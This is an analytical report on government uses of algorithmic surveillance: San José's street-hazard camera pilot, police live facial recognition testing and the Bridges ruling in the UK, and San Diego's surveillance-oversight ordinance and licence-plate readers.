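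Young and Kneese mostly credit the article, which raised many of the same concerns as the assessment but reached far more people and prompted a response from the city. Their account is fairly credible because researchers would normally prefer to credit their own work. The timing also fits, but they say the privacy office had anticipated the concerns and intended to use residents' feedback before any wider deployment.

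Other causes probably contributed. The U.S. Department of Transportation attributes the decision to drop encampments and graffiti as targets to "capacity limitations and privacy concerns". The software was also only 12.5% accurate at recognising lived-in vehicles, which would have made it easy to give up. The assessment seems to have influenced what replaced these targets, since it had found that road safety was a priority for residents. Nobody can tell whether the city would have made the same change without the article, or whether the article would have had the same effect if the software had worked well.

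Young and Kneese conclude that impact assessments are largely procedural. They bring people together and produce a record, but they rarely compel an organisation to act on what it hears. Young and Kneese recommend that assessors report directly to senior officials, hold some sessions in public and build alliances with journalists. They also value the delay an assessment causes, because it gives staff time to reconsider. But a city may be less willing to give assessors access if it expects them to brief reporters. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* similarly concludes from all three trials that findings have influence when there is outside pressure, and that an assessment may otherwise become symbolic.

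San José's partners thought that a public assessment, or earlier publication, could have addressed some of the concerns in the article. They also saw assessments as a way to prevent a backlash. Preventing a backlash could be good for residents if the city fixes the problem first, but an assessment that only reassures people would weaken the pressure that seems to have changed the pilot.

The change of targets did not end the policy that worried residents. In November 2024, the Office of Mayor Matt Mahan announced in *San José to Launch Pilot Program Addressing Oversized and Lived-in Vehicles* (2024) that transportation staff had spent two months counting these vehicles across the city by hand, to prepare for a programme to monitor and enforce parking rules. The fear that information about lived-in vehicles would be used for enforcement was therefore realistic, even though staff rather than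 software collected it. When the city announced the pilot's accuracy results in September 2025, it still listed lived-in vehicles among the things the technology could detect. It may have been describing the first phase, but it did not explain that the pilot's aims had changed.

### Phase two and its 70%

A $260,000 grant from the Toyota Mobility Foundation paid for a second phase, with cameras on more vehicles and more attention to bike lanes and pavements. The city held two webinars in February 2025, aimed at groups such as bicycle clubs, and asked for comments at a street festival in June. Lizzette Arias of US Ignite, a non-profit that supported the pilot, reports that the team put more emphasis on bike lanes as a result. This is evidence that the city listened to some residents, but because it had invited cyclists to take part, their influence doesn't show that it heard from a representative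 group.

People who answered the city's survey were comfortable with the technology only if humans oversaw it. Yet a diagram Arias includes of the planned system shows reports going straight to city departments without requiring a person to verify what the software detected. The city could provide oversight in other ways, such as auditing a sample of reports. But checking each report before a crew leaves would be the more obvious way to meet the residents' condition, especially for rubbish alerts that might show someone's belongings.

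In early 2026, the city announced that the software had flagged nearly 70% of issues before residents reported them, according to StateScoop's *San Jose, California, reports success with AI-powered streets pilot projects*. The city also said the software had detected 50% more non-pothole hazards, such as mattresses and overgrown vegetation, than residents had reported.

The 70% figure could mean two very different things. Suppose the cameras flag 1,000 problems. Residents have already reported 300 of them, report another 50 later and never report the remaining 650. The software flagged 70% of the 1,000 before any resident did, but it was first for only 50 of the 350 that residents ever reported, or 14%. The 650 unreported problems might be serious hazards in neighbourhoods where few people complain, or small cracks that nobody thought worth reporting.

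Detecting a problem earlier helps only if the repair also comes earlier. In September 2025, a city spokesperson said the pilot had not yet changed operations (Thorpe, 2025, *San José reports 97 percent pothole detection in AI pilot*). The 70% figure does not show how much earlier the software flagged each problem or whether a crew arrived any sooner.

### Who gets the repairs

San José residents can report street problems through the city's 311 service, which receives about 300,000 requests a year. The service favours people who know about it and have time to use it, so the requests may not show where all the problems are. Ala'a Kolkaila, a fellow working in city hall, makes this point in Data-Smart City Solutions' *Fellowship Field Notes*.

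San Diego provides some evidence that this matters. Over three months in 2026, the city sent crews to look for potholes in neighbourhoods that had historically made fewer requests, and they repaired more than 1,100 that nobody had reported, according to the City of San Diego (2026). The city gave no comparable figure for other neighbourhoods, so the result doesn't show how large the difference in reporting is. It does suggest that a city can reach some of these neighbourhoods simply by sending people to look.

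Cameras could reduce the advantage of people who complain, but they favour the streets that camera vehicles use. Stephen Caines, San José's chief innovation officer, told StateScoop that city vehicles drive almost every street, but Fortune (2025) describes cameras on only a few street sweepers and parking enforcement vehicles. Sweepers probably cover residential streets fairly evenly, while parking officers may spend more time in busy districts or where residents complain about parked cars.

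An invented example shows how much the routes matter. Two neighbourhoods have 100 potholes each. Residents report 60 in the first and 20 in the second. The software finds 97% of the potholes on any street that a camera vehicle visits. The table assumes that the cameras are equally likely to find reported and unreported potholes.

| How the city learns about potholes | First neighbourhood | Second neighbourhood | Gap |
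|---|---|---|---|
| Residents only | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Residents, plus cameras on 90% of streets in the first and 50% in the second | 95 | 59 | 36 |
| Residents, plus cameras on 90% of streets in both | 95 | 90 | 5 |

The same software almost eliminates the gap with one set of routes and barely changes it with the other. Even equal detection would not guarantee equal repairs, because a city that finds more potholes than it can fix still has to choose which ones to repair.

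Software can also work less well in some neighbourhoods. San José's planning document notes that if the training images came mainly from wealthier areas, the software might miss problems in poorer ones and mistake older cars for abandoned vehicles. The document proposes comparing accuracy between communities but warns that equal accuracy can hide opposite errors. Suppose half the objects in each of two neighbourhoods are real problems. Software that flags everything in one neighbourhood and nothing in the other is 50% accurate in both, but only one gets any repairs. The city would therefore need to compare missed problems and false alerts separately, which it could not do citywide with footage mostly from one district.

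To find out whether the pilot changed who gets repairs, the city would need to record for each neighbourhood:

- how often a camera vehicle drove down each street
- when a camera and a resident each first reported a problem, and how serious it was
- when a crew repaired it
- what inspectors found on a random sample of streets, including some that the cameras had not visited

It could then compare the change in repair times where cameras operated with the change elsewhere, as the studies of gunshot sensors did with police response times. Grouping the results by residents' income and language would show who benefited.

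San José does not appear to have published these data. It did publish the first-phase findings it had promised, but not until April 2025. It had planned to release them after the pilot ended in 2024. The phase two results reported in early 2026 cover detections, not repairs. In StateScoop's *AI now powers street hazard detection in San Jose, Calif*, Caines said the city was still collecting data and had to finish moving its 311 service to new software before it could measure some results.

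Caines proposes measuring success by a fall in residents' reports while satisfaction stays steady. A fall would be welcome if crews had already fixed the problems, but reports could also fall because people assume the cameras have seen everything, as may have happened with gunshot calls in Pittsburgh. People who never used the 311 service could benefit most from automatic detection, but they would not affect the number of reports.

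### Whether recorded input changes decisions

In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (October 2026), Pandey and Saxena argue more generally that consultation often changes little because agencies record comments that fit their own categories, such as a preference about data security, and filter out those that would limit their power, such as a demand not to use a system at all. They call this the "legibility trap".

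The two researchers examined 22 documents: eight about Allegheny County's tool for screening reports of child abuse, seven about facial recognition in Detroit, and seven about surveillance rules in Oakland. These included contracts, policies, evaluations, laws and some documents from community groups. For each document, the researchers noted who spoke, how residents' contributions and the reasons for decisions were described, where residents' views appeared, and which of the community groups' points were missing. They settled disagreements by discussion and did not report how often they had agreed.

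In Allegheny County, an official document describes community engagement as a priority and records six meetings about the project. But the outside participants named in the county's evaluation were mainly professionals, such as service providers, advocates and a family court judge. The documents do not show that any families whose data the tool used took part. Affected families had told other researchers that the tool treated poverty as a sign of bad parenting, but the official documents do not show that the county considered this objection.

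Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or council approval. Residents opposed it at several council hearings, but the council voted to extend the contract in 2020. Tawana Petty, an organiser, had told council members that the technology was racially biased and that mostly white cities were banning it while Detroit used it on Black residents. James Tate, a council member, replied in effect that victims of crime wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena conclude that the council treated a charge of racial injustice as one preference to weigh against another.

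Oakland is their main counterexample. After residents organised against the surveillance hub there, the city passed a law that stops the council from approving a technology until it has considered a privacy commission's advice and decided that the benefits outweigh the costs. The researchers attribute Oakland's partial success to four conditions: the power to refuse existed before any particular consultation, the body was outside the police, the agency had the burden of proof, and reviews took place every year. But a lawsuit accused the police and the City Attorney's Office of withholding documents from the commission. The commission's nine volunteers also had no full-time staff.

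Years of organising in Detroit led to a 2021 law that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city adopts new surveillance technology. The law lets the police decide what counts as an emergency exception, which may weaken it considerably, but it still gave residents a power they had not had before.

The study is good evidence of what official documents omit but weaker evidence of what caused the decisions, because officials may act on reasons they never wrote down or ignore concerns they recorded. For the Detroit vote, the researchers relied on a news report rather than the council's own minutes. They chose the three cases for their differences, so the cases cannot show how often consultation fails.

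Allegheny officials may also have learned more than the documents show. Erin Dalton, who directs the county's human services department, described a project to identify children at high risk of abuse and offer their families support. According to the GSA summary, Dalton said that simplifying the model did little to improve trust, and that people cared more about whether staff would treat families with respect and provide things like diapers and meals. This suggests that some officials hear objections that go beyond the software, though Dalton gave no example of the county abandoning a model because of them.

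San José residents feared that the city would use the cameras to punish homeless people, but the federal summary lists only "privacy concerns" and limited capacity as reasons for dropping encampments from the cameras' targets. Blurring faces would address privacy concerns but would not stop the city from towing somebody's home. Much of the residents' objection is therefore missing from the record, as Pandey and Saxena would predict. The city still changed its targets, however, which challenges another part of their argument.

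Pandey and Saxena say that a single consultation could disprove their theory if it gave residents real control over a deployed system without any outside legal authority. San José does not quite qualify, because the software was still in a pilot and much of the pressure came from a newspaper. But it shows that public attention can sometimes change a project that residents have no legal power to refuse.

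## London and South Wales: testing police facial recognition for unequal errors

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with photographs of people the police are looking for. Unlike the software used in Paris and Cannes, it identifies individuals, so a mistake can lead officers to stop the wrong person. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) and South Wales Police ran trials in the late 2010s. A Cardiff resident took South Wales Police to court, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had not done enough to check its software for bias. Later tests measured errors by sex and ethnicity, which the French evaluation did not do.

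### From a face in the crowd to a police stop

Before a deployment, police compile a watchlist of photographs, usually from custody records. As people walk past, the software converts each face into a numerical template, compares it with every photograph on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score between 0 and 1. If a score reaches a set threshold, officers receive an alert with both pictures. They decide whether the match is credible and whether to stop the person and check their identity.

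A lower threshold produces more false alerts, and so does a longer watchlist, because the software then compares every face with more photographs.

Police often quote false alerts as a share of everyone scanned. That share can be tiny even when most alerts are wrong, because hardly anyone in a crowd is on the watchlist. Suppose that 30,000 people pass the cameras in a day and ten of them are on the list. The table applies error rates from Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, for two versions of NeoFace, the NEC software that both forces used:

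| | Older version | Version tested in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 72% | 89% |
| False alerts per person scanned | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Correct alerts | 7 | 9 |
| False alerts | 30 | 5 |
| Share of alerts that are wrong | 81% | 36% |

With only two wanted people in the crowd, the newer system's share of wrong alerts would rise to about three-quarters.

### Forty-two alerts in London

The Met ran ten trials between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, describe the last six, in Stratford, Soho and Romford, which they watched from the control rooms. They had outside research funding, and the Met gave them its documents and access to its planning meetings. They analysed 42 alerts:

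| What happened after the alert | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Officers rejected the match | 16 |
| Officers lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| An identity check showed the match was wrong | 14 |
| An identity check showed the match was right | 8 |
| Total | 42 |

Identity checks confirmed 8 of the 42 alerts, or 19%. From this, the press claimed that the system was 81% inaccurate, and the Met attacked the findings (Thompson, 2019, *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*). The police objected to the denominator and preferred to divide false alerts by the number of faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about 0.1%.

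The police measure is useful to a passer-by who wants to know the chance of a false match. Fussey and Murray's measure is better for an officer deciding whether to stop someone, who needs to know what share of alerts are correct. Their figure of 19% is a minimum, because nobody checked the identity of the other 20 people. If all 20 had been on the watchlist, precision would have been 67%. The true figure was probably much closer to 19%, since some of the rejected alerts had matched a person to someone of a different sex or ethnicity.

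Evaluators of the South Wales trials used a third method, counting an alert as false if officers rejected it. This method would give an error rate of 38% in London. It assumes that officers judge alerts correctly, which is hard to defend when 14 of the 22 people stopped in London were not the people officers were looking for.

Officers accepted every match until midway through the third trial that Fussey and Murray observed. At one briefing, an officer called the technology "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". Control room staff sometimes radioed a description to officers on the street while still deciding whether the match was credible, and every time, those officers tried to stop the person. When those in the van disagreed about a match, the policy was to intervene. Fussey and Murray call this a "presumption to intervene".

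Handheld devices were supposed to provide a second check, but they did not apply the threshold, so they also displayed weaker matches. Street officers never rejected a match that the control room had accepted, but they often overruled its decisions not to stop someone. In the last trial they decided at least five stops, two of them correctly. The control room had rejected one of those two matches, so human review can also discard a correct match.

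A higher threshold might have helped more than the human checks did. The Met used 0.55, the manufacturer's recommended setting. Fussey and Murray list the score for each alert in Soho and Romford, where eight stops were correct and nine were wrong. A threshold of 0.60 would have prevented eight of the nine wrong stops, but also two of the eight correct ones. These numbers are small, and it is easy to choose a good threshold after seeing the results.

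Even a correct match could lead to an unjustified stop, because staff assembled the watchlists by hand from several databases and some entries were out of date. In Romford, the software correctly recognised a person whose case the courts had already dealt with, and did so again about an hour later.

The Met described the trials as research, but people could not freely opt out, as they can in medical research. Police could treat avoiding the cameras as suspicious. Officers stopped some people who did so, and the first Romford trial ended early because so many officers were busy arresting people who had refused to walk past the cameras.

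The Met published no detailed information about the trials until July 2018, after the first five. It based its "community impact assessments" on police statistics and intelligence, without asking residents. In a 2019 survey of 1,092 Londoners, 57% considered police use of the technology acceptable, but only 45% of those aged 16 to 24 did. Fussey and Murray also thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the trials unlawful, because no law explicitly authorised them.

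### The Bridges judgment

Ed Bridges of Cardiff took South Wales Police to court over two deployments of facial recognition, on 21 December 2017 and 27 March 2018. The force's cameras had scanned him both times, once at a protest, according to *Bridges v South Wales Police* (Goulding, 2021), a presentation by a lawyer at the human rights group Liberty.

One of Bridges's arguments relied on the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010. The duty requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. He argued that South Wales Police had never properly considered whether the software made more mistakes about women or ethnic minorities.

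A lower court dismissed the claim in 2019. It saw no particular reason to assume that the software's reliability varied by sex or ethnicity, and it gave weight to the fact that an officer checked each match (quoted in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors*). The Court of Appeal reversed that decision on 11 August 2020 (Court of Appeal, *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors Press Summary*, 2020).

The appeal judges thought the lower court had reasoned in the wrong order. A public body that has never looked for bias will have no evidence of it, and the duty exists to make the body look. An officer's check was not enough either, since people also make mistakes when they compare faces. The London trials had produced many examples of such mistakes.

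The *Bridges* judgment describes the duty as continuing and "non-delegable", and says that a public body that lacks relevant information must obtain it. This matters most when a vendor withholds information, as NEC did when it would not disclose details of the data used to train the software. The court accepted that a company might have commercial reasons for secrecy, but this did not relieve the police of their duty. South Wales Police had neither tested the software for bias nor asked anyone independent to do so.

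Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, see the case as a dispute about who must test for discrimination, the government or the person affected. Putting the burden on the government makes sense because an individual has almost no way to test. Bridges could not have found out how often the cameras misidentified other people. Testing was also difficult for the force, because its software automatically deleted faces that did not match. Deletion protects privacy, but ordinary deployments then leave no record from which to calculate error rates by group. Even if a vendor refuses to share its training data, a police force can test the software by recruiting volunteers, putting their photographs on a watchlist and counting the mistakes.

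The court did not find that the software was biased. Goudie (2020), in *PSED*, explains that the duty concerns process rather than outcome, and that the judges valued a good process because it leads to better decisions and makes authorities accountable to the public. The judgment therefore sets no maximum error rate. A force that finds a gap in error rates between groups, considers it rigorously and keeps using the software may still satisfy this duty, although other discrimination and privacy laws would apply.

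The court also ruled that South Wales Police had left its officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to deploy the cameras. Computer Weekly reports that the government later argued that national police guidance had solved this problem and that independent testing now satisfied the equality duty.

### Planting 405 people in the crowd

In August 2021, the Met obtained Home Office funding for such a test. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, ran it for both forces the following summer, using methods much better suited to finding bias than those of the earlier trials.

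The laboratory recruited 405 people, mostly through agencies that supply film extras, and some police cadets. Participants walked past the cameras about ten times each on average during five real deployments, four in London's West End and one in Cardiff. After each pass, staff scanned a barcode on the participant's badge, which gave the laboratory an independent record of who had walked by and when. None of the participants was on the live watchlist, so the test did not interfere with the police operation.

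Mansfield's team later replayed the video against other watchlists. They measured recall with watchlists that included the participants' photographs. For false matches, they used a list of about 178,000 custody photographs, none of them of participants, split almost equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. That list was about 20 times longer than any watchlist the police had used, so rare errors occurred often enough to count.

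The last three columns of this table show how many participants in each group had at least one false match:

| Threshold | Recall | False matches per pass | Asian (98 people) | Black (111 people) | White (170 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8 | 22 | 3 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

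At a threshold of 0.56, the software falsely matched 20% of Black participants, 8% of Asian participants and 2% of white participants. At 0.64 it falsely matched nobody, but it missed about a fifth of the people it should have recognised. Mansfield recommends a threshold of at least 0.60 where possible. The Met's earlier trials used 0.55, although scores from the older software may not be comparable.

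More sensitive face-detection settings raised recall at 0.60 from 85% to 89%. With those settings, it varied by sex and ethnicity as follows:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 91% | 90% |
| Black | 83% | 90% |
| White | 89% | 88% |

On the most crowded day, recall was 77% for people shorter than 170 cm and 91% for taller people, probably because others in the crowd hid shorter people from the camera. Since women are shorter on average, a badly placed camera could miss women more often than men, even if the software was equally accurate for both when their faces were visible.

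### What a sample of 405 can rule out

Mansfield counts the system as "equitable" if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. This rule is generous, because a small study often cannot detect a real difference. Recall was seven percentage points lower for Black women than for everyone else, with a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. But the sample included only 60 Black women, and the results are consistent with a true gap of anywhere from almost nothing to about 14 points.

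It would be better to decide in advance how large a gap is acceptable and require the test to rule out anything larger. To rule out a gap of more than five points, the laboratory would have needed at least 130 Black women in its test, even if the true gap was zero.

At a threshold of 0.60, with the more sensitive settings, the software falsely matched seven participants: four Asian, three Black and none white. Mansfield does not consider this imbalance statistically significant. However, white people made 45% of the passes, so if everyone had been equally likely to be falsely matched, the chance that none of the seven would be white is about 1.5%. This is one of several comparisons a reader could make after seeing the results, so it is weak evidence by itself. But the pattern is the same as at the lower thresholds, where the evidence is much stronger.

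There were no false matches at a threshold of 0.64, but the true rate could still be about 3 in 4,000 passes. It could even be somewhat higher, because the same 405 people made all the passes and some faces are much more prone to false matches than others.

The effect on real crowds also depends on the watchlist. The number of false alerts is roughly proportional to the list's length, so a list of 10,000 photographs should produce about a tenth as many as a list of 100,000. For a list of 10,000 that resembles the people the Met arrests, Mansfield estimates that at a threshold of 0.60 the software would falsely match about one in 4,300 Black men and one in 4,700 Black women, but fewer than one in 10,000 white people of either sex. A list of 1,000 that resembles arrests in South Wales would falsely match fewer than one in 100,000 people in every group. A force can therefore reduce unequal errors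 by shortening its watchlist, as well as by raising its threshold.

The 89% recall that the laboratory measured is probably optimistic for everyday use. The laboratory photographed participants around the time of the test, whereas real watchlist pictures may be years old, and it told them not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. It also excluded people of mixed and other ethnicities from its comparison of groups. The test did not include officers, so it could not show whether they are more likely to accept a false match when the person is Black.

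Police and campaigners described the results differently. *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), a police summary from Science & Technology in Policing, reported no statistically significant difference between groups at some settings. Big Brother Watch (2023), which campaigns against the technology, said that the software had significant race and sex biases and that police could use settings to mitigate them. The study gives good evidence of racial differences in false matches at low thresholds, but weak evidence of a difference between the sexes.

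### Essex pauses its cameras

Test results for one company's software provide little evidence about another's. Essex Police used Corsight's software, which University of Cambridge researchers tested with nearly 200 volunteers during one of the force's deployments. It recognised about half of those on the watchlist, and false alerts were "extremely rare", according to Roch Valley Radio's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*.

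Computer Weekly reports that the study, published in March 2026, found the software was more likely to recognise men than women, and significantly more likely to recognise Black people than people of other ethnicities. In the NEC test, by contrast, recall had been lowest for Black women.

A higher recall for Black people means that a Black person on the watchlist was more likely to be caught than a white person on the same list. It does not mean that the cameras mistook more innocent Black people for suspects. Although police were looking for everyone they found, there are still good reasons to correct the difference, because it gives Black people a greater risk of arrest for the same offence and the victims of white offenders less benefit from the cameras. Unequal false alerts are a greater concern for innocent passers-by.

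In March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, disclosed in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that Essex had paused its deployments over the risks to accuracy and fairness. By then the force had scanned 2.5 million faces, according to Big Brother Watch (2026), which said it had warned about the lack of accuracy checks almost a year before. Essex should have done such a test much earlier, because the equality duty applies before a public body starts using a system as well as afterwards. But the pause shows that testing can change what a police force does.

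It was also short-lived. Essex updated the software, revised its policies and was ready to resume by 20 March, according to Big Brother Watch's *BBC* (2026). Crow's Nest's *Suffolk Constabulary will deploy live…* (2026) reported that its vans were operating in Basildon and Southend in October.

The National Physical Laboratory has also tested a version of Corsight's software, using the same method and dataset as the NEC test, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*. Reusing the dataset makes the two products easier to compare. But both tests rely on the same 60 Black women, so the new test cannot detect small gaps any more reliably than the old one.

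The National Physical Laboratory (2025) also used the dataset to test the software that searches the Police National Database for faces in still images rather than live video, and found bias. According to the Home Office's summary, *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, police were confident that their training and procedures protected the public from it. The Court of Appeal had rejected a similar reliance on human checks in *Bridges*, but this time police chiefs also updated their equality assessments and the Home Office asked for an independent inspection. Police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, said that the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design". DIGIT reported that the data protection regulator was disappointed not to have been told sooner.

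### Deployments and plans for a new law

Thirteen forces were using live facial recognition by the end of 2025, and in January 2026 the home secretary announced that the number of camera vans would rise from 10 to 50. The following results come from SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), McMillan (2026), in *ALL YOUR FACES ARE BELONG TO US*, and Crow's Nest:

| Deployment | People scanned | Reported result |
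|---|---|---|
| Croydon, south London, October 2025 to March 2026 | Over 470,000 | 173 arrests |
| Peterborough, May and June 2026 | 56,534 | 10 alerts, 9 confirmed |
| Suffolk, August 2026 | 80,000 | 4 arrests |

Peterborough's precision of 90% is far higher than the Met's in its early trials, although with only ten alerts the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. Its watchlists had fewer than 600 people each, which would have kept false alerts down. Errors are so few that no single force can tell from its own deployments whether they fall unequally between demographic groups. Police would need to pool their records nationally or keep testing with volunteers.

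Croydon made about seven times as many arrests per person scanned as Suffolk. The difference could be due to the watchlists, the locations or how many officers were available, so it is not evidence that Croydon's cameras were more accurate. These totals also do not show how many wanted people walked past unnoticed.

A correct match also might not lead to an arrest. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Police may consider the other 79 checks worthwhile, but an evaluation should report them separately from arrests.

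The Home Office adds that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year, but it gives no figure for a similar area without cameras, so the fall is not yet clear evidence that the cameras helped. Karen Yeung, a law professor who co-wrote a study of police trials, said that earlier trials had not given clear evidence of operational benefits, according to Solicitor News' *UK government consults on facial recognition legal framework amid privacy concerns*.

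On 4 November 2026, after a public consultation, the government announced plans for a specific law. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes a single independent oversight body that would monitor compliance and enforce standards. In serious cases, it could seek an injunction to stop a force from using the technology. Police would have to use independently tested software and deploy it only where they believed wanted people might be present.

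Compulsory testing would go further than *Bridges*, which left each public body to work out how to meet its duty. The value of testing will depend on how large a gap in error rates between groups the rules allow and how many people each test includes. The Home Office already describes a new algorithm for searching still images as "without bias", but a test of a few hundred people could not establish that.

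William Webster, the independent commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plans but listed the questions they leave open in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026): who will decide whether a particular use is effective and acceptable, how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the new body will have enough resources. On 17 November he was still waiting for the government to put the bill before Parliament. The Met planned to have fixed cameras running in the West End and Soho by the end of the year.

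## San Diego: street-light cameras and public oversight

San Diego put cameras in its street lights to collect data on traffic and parking, and police later started using the footage. The dispute that followed led to an ordinance requiring public review of surveillance technology before the city adopts it and every year afterwards. Under that ordinance, the council approved a second network in 2023, this time with licence-plate readers, and voted to end it in November 2026.

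### Traffic sensors that became police cameras

In 2016 the city agreed to spend $30 million on sensors for about 3,000 street lights. The Sustainability Department proposed the project, and Cities Today reports that the city promoted it as a way to save money and improve traffic. Police took well over a year to realise that the lights contained cameras, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by PANA, an immigrant-support group that campaigned against the cameras. Officers began using the footage in 2018, notably to investigate a fatal shooting at a restaurant. The footage also helped convict a sheriff's deputy who had shot a fleeing man.

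The cameras' purpose changed without anyone installing new equipment. Many residents first learned in 2019 that the street lights had cameras, according to UC San Diego Design Lab's *San Diego council committee unanimously approves ordinances targeting surveillance technology*. About 30 community organisations formed the TRUST SD Coalition and worked with council member Monica Montgomery Steppe on two laws, one to regulate surveillance technology and one to create a privacy board.

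In September 2020, Mayor Kevin Faulconer ordered the street-light sensors and cameras turned off until two oversight ordinances were in place. The council unanimously backed both that November (Wray, 2020, *San Diego City Council backs surveillance technology ordinances*), but did not adopt the surveillance ordinance until 2022.

### How the ordinance works

The ordinance covers any device or software that collects information "capable of being associated with any individual or group". The buyer's intentions make no difference, so a sustainability department that wanted traffic sensors with cameras would have to go through the same review as the police:

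1. Departments identify the surveillance technology they already have, because the ordinance covers existing tools as well as new ones.
2. For each technology, the department writes an impact report, which describes its purpose, locations, cost and effects on rights, and a use policy, which sets out who may use it and for what.
3. The department holds community meetings and collects comments.
4. The Privacy Advisory Board, nine volunteers whom the mayor appoints and the council confirms, reviews the documents and advises the council.
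5. The council votes, and can reject the board's advice.
6. Every year, the department reports on uses, data sharing, complaints, audits, breaches, effectiveness and costs. The board advises whether use should continue, change or stop, and the council decides again.

The yearly vote is the main difference from a one-off impact assessment like San José's.

The city could not complete any of these reviews before September 2023, when the one-year grace period for existing technology was due to end. Cities Today reports that an amendment extended the period to 2026, because the city would otherwise probably have had to pause tools that staff used every day. The extension let unreviewed technology operate for up to four years after the ordinance passed.

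Police can also use unapproved technology in an emergency that threatens death, serious injury or significant property damage, as long as they report it. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Smart Streetlights Update* (2024) says police used this exception in July 2024 to put cameras at 14 locations in the Hillcrest neighbourhood before the Pride festival. The city knows the date of Pride months ahead, so using an emergency exception seems inappropriate unless police had a specific threat in mind.

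The board could not examine the decision at the time because it had too few members for a quorum and held no meetings between May and September 2024. KPBS's *San Diego’s surveillance watchdog hobbled as mayor leaves vacancies unfilled* (2024) reports that privacy advocates blamed the mayor, Todd Gloria, for leaving seats empty.

### What the impact report left unmeasured

In 2023 the police proposed 500 new street-light cameras with plate readers. A plate reader photographs passing vehicles, converts each plate number to text and stores it with the time and place. It alerts police if the number is on a "hotlist" of stolen or wanted vehicles. Officers can also search the stored records to see where a vehicle has been.

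The San Diego Police Department's *Surveillance Impact Report* describes the equipment clearly. The lights would cost about $2 million a year, plus $1.5 million for installation, and would store video for 15 days. Police would choose locations mainly based on violent crime and investigators' advice. They would not use facial recognition or point cameras at places of worship, immigration buildings or reproductive health centres. The system would black out private areas such as windows before recording, so nobody could recover those images.

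The report is much weaker on how the cameras would affect people. Its "Impact" section asserts that the technology safeguards civil liberties, and its "Mitigations" section repeats much of the same text. The report does not estimate how often the software misreads a plate or how many innocent drivers the police might stop as a result.

It also does not measure who would bear the burden of surveillance. Some residents objected that District 8 would get too many cameras. Police replied that they had chosen the sites using crime data and officers' advice, and had not targeted any protected group. That reply addresses deliberate discrimination, but residents could still have used the number of cameras per thousand people in each district. Tamrat later noted that the cameras were dense in Districts 4, 8 and 9.

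The report also states that police would use information from the lights only after a qualifying crime, such as a shooting. Yet it describes hotlist alerts, which officers receive as soon as a listed vehicle passes.

Police cited 400 cases to show that the earlier cameras had been useful. They said that 100 would have gone unsolved without the footage, that it had significantly helped in another 100, and that it might not have mattered in the remaining 200. They called this a success rate of about 50%. The figure depends on the department's own judgement of what would have happened without the cameras, though it may well be right.

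Public opinion looked very different depending on how police collected it. Of 394 online comments, 324 were negative. But in a survey of 914 adults, weighted to match the city's population, 42% said plate readers would make them feel safer and 13% said less safe. The survey is better evidence of what the whole city thought, because anyone could comment online, and could do so more than once.

However, police wrote the survey's questions, and the results they reported were about missing people and violent crime. They acknowledged that support tended to fall for less serious offences. The results did not cover sharing data with other agencies, which later became one of the main objections.

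### When the council overruled its board

In June 2023 the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board unanimously advised the council to reject the police department's proposal. A draft of its advice, *San Diego Police Department Proposal to Acquire Smart Streetlights*, argued that the police had left out critical information that the ordinance required. The council approved the cameras in August.

In November the board warned that the contract did not prohibit the vendors from sharing data. The city gave final approval that month to a five-year agreement with Ubicquia, which supplied the cameras, and Flock Safety, which supplied the plate readers (City of San Diego's *Crime-Solving Cameras First to Receive Authorization Under Surveillance Ordinance* (2023)).

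The board had more influence over how police used the system. In April 2025 it asked for stricter audits of surveillance technology. The department ordered quarterly audits within days, and in July it told officers to give a specific case or event number for each use instead of a vague reason.

These changes did not satisfy the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board. Its *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) praised the police for cooperating but concluded that neither they nor Flock was complying with the ordinance. It advised the council to suspend the plate readers until police had fixed several problems, including weak supervision of Flock and inadequate responses to residents' complaints.

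The council reviewed 54 police use policies in December 2025. After nearly six hours, it approved 52 unanimously, the street-light cameras by 6–2 and the plate readers by 5–3, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025). Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025) reports that police had agreed to accept or consider most of the board's recommendations. The next day, two council leaders asked police to look into other vendors.

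### A year of searches and alerts

The San Diego Police Department's *Annual Surveillance Report 2025* gives these figures for the plate readers:

| Measure | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Searches by officers | More than 244,000 |
| Hotlist alerts | 114,172 |
| Cases in which the plate readers helped significantly | 361 |
| Arrests | 269 |
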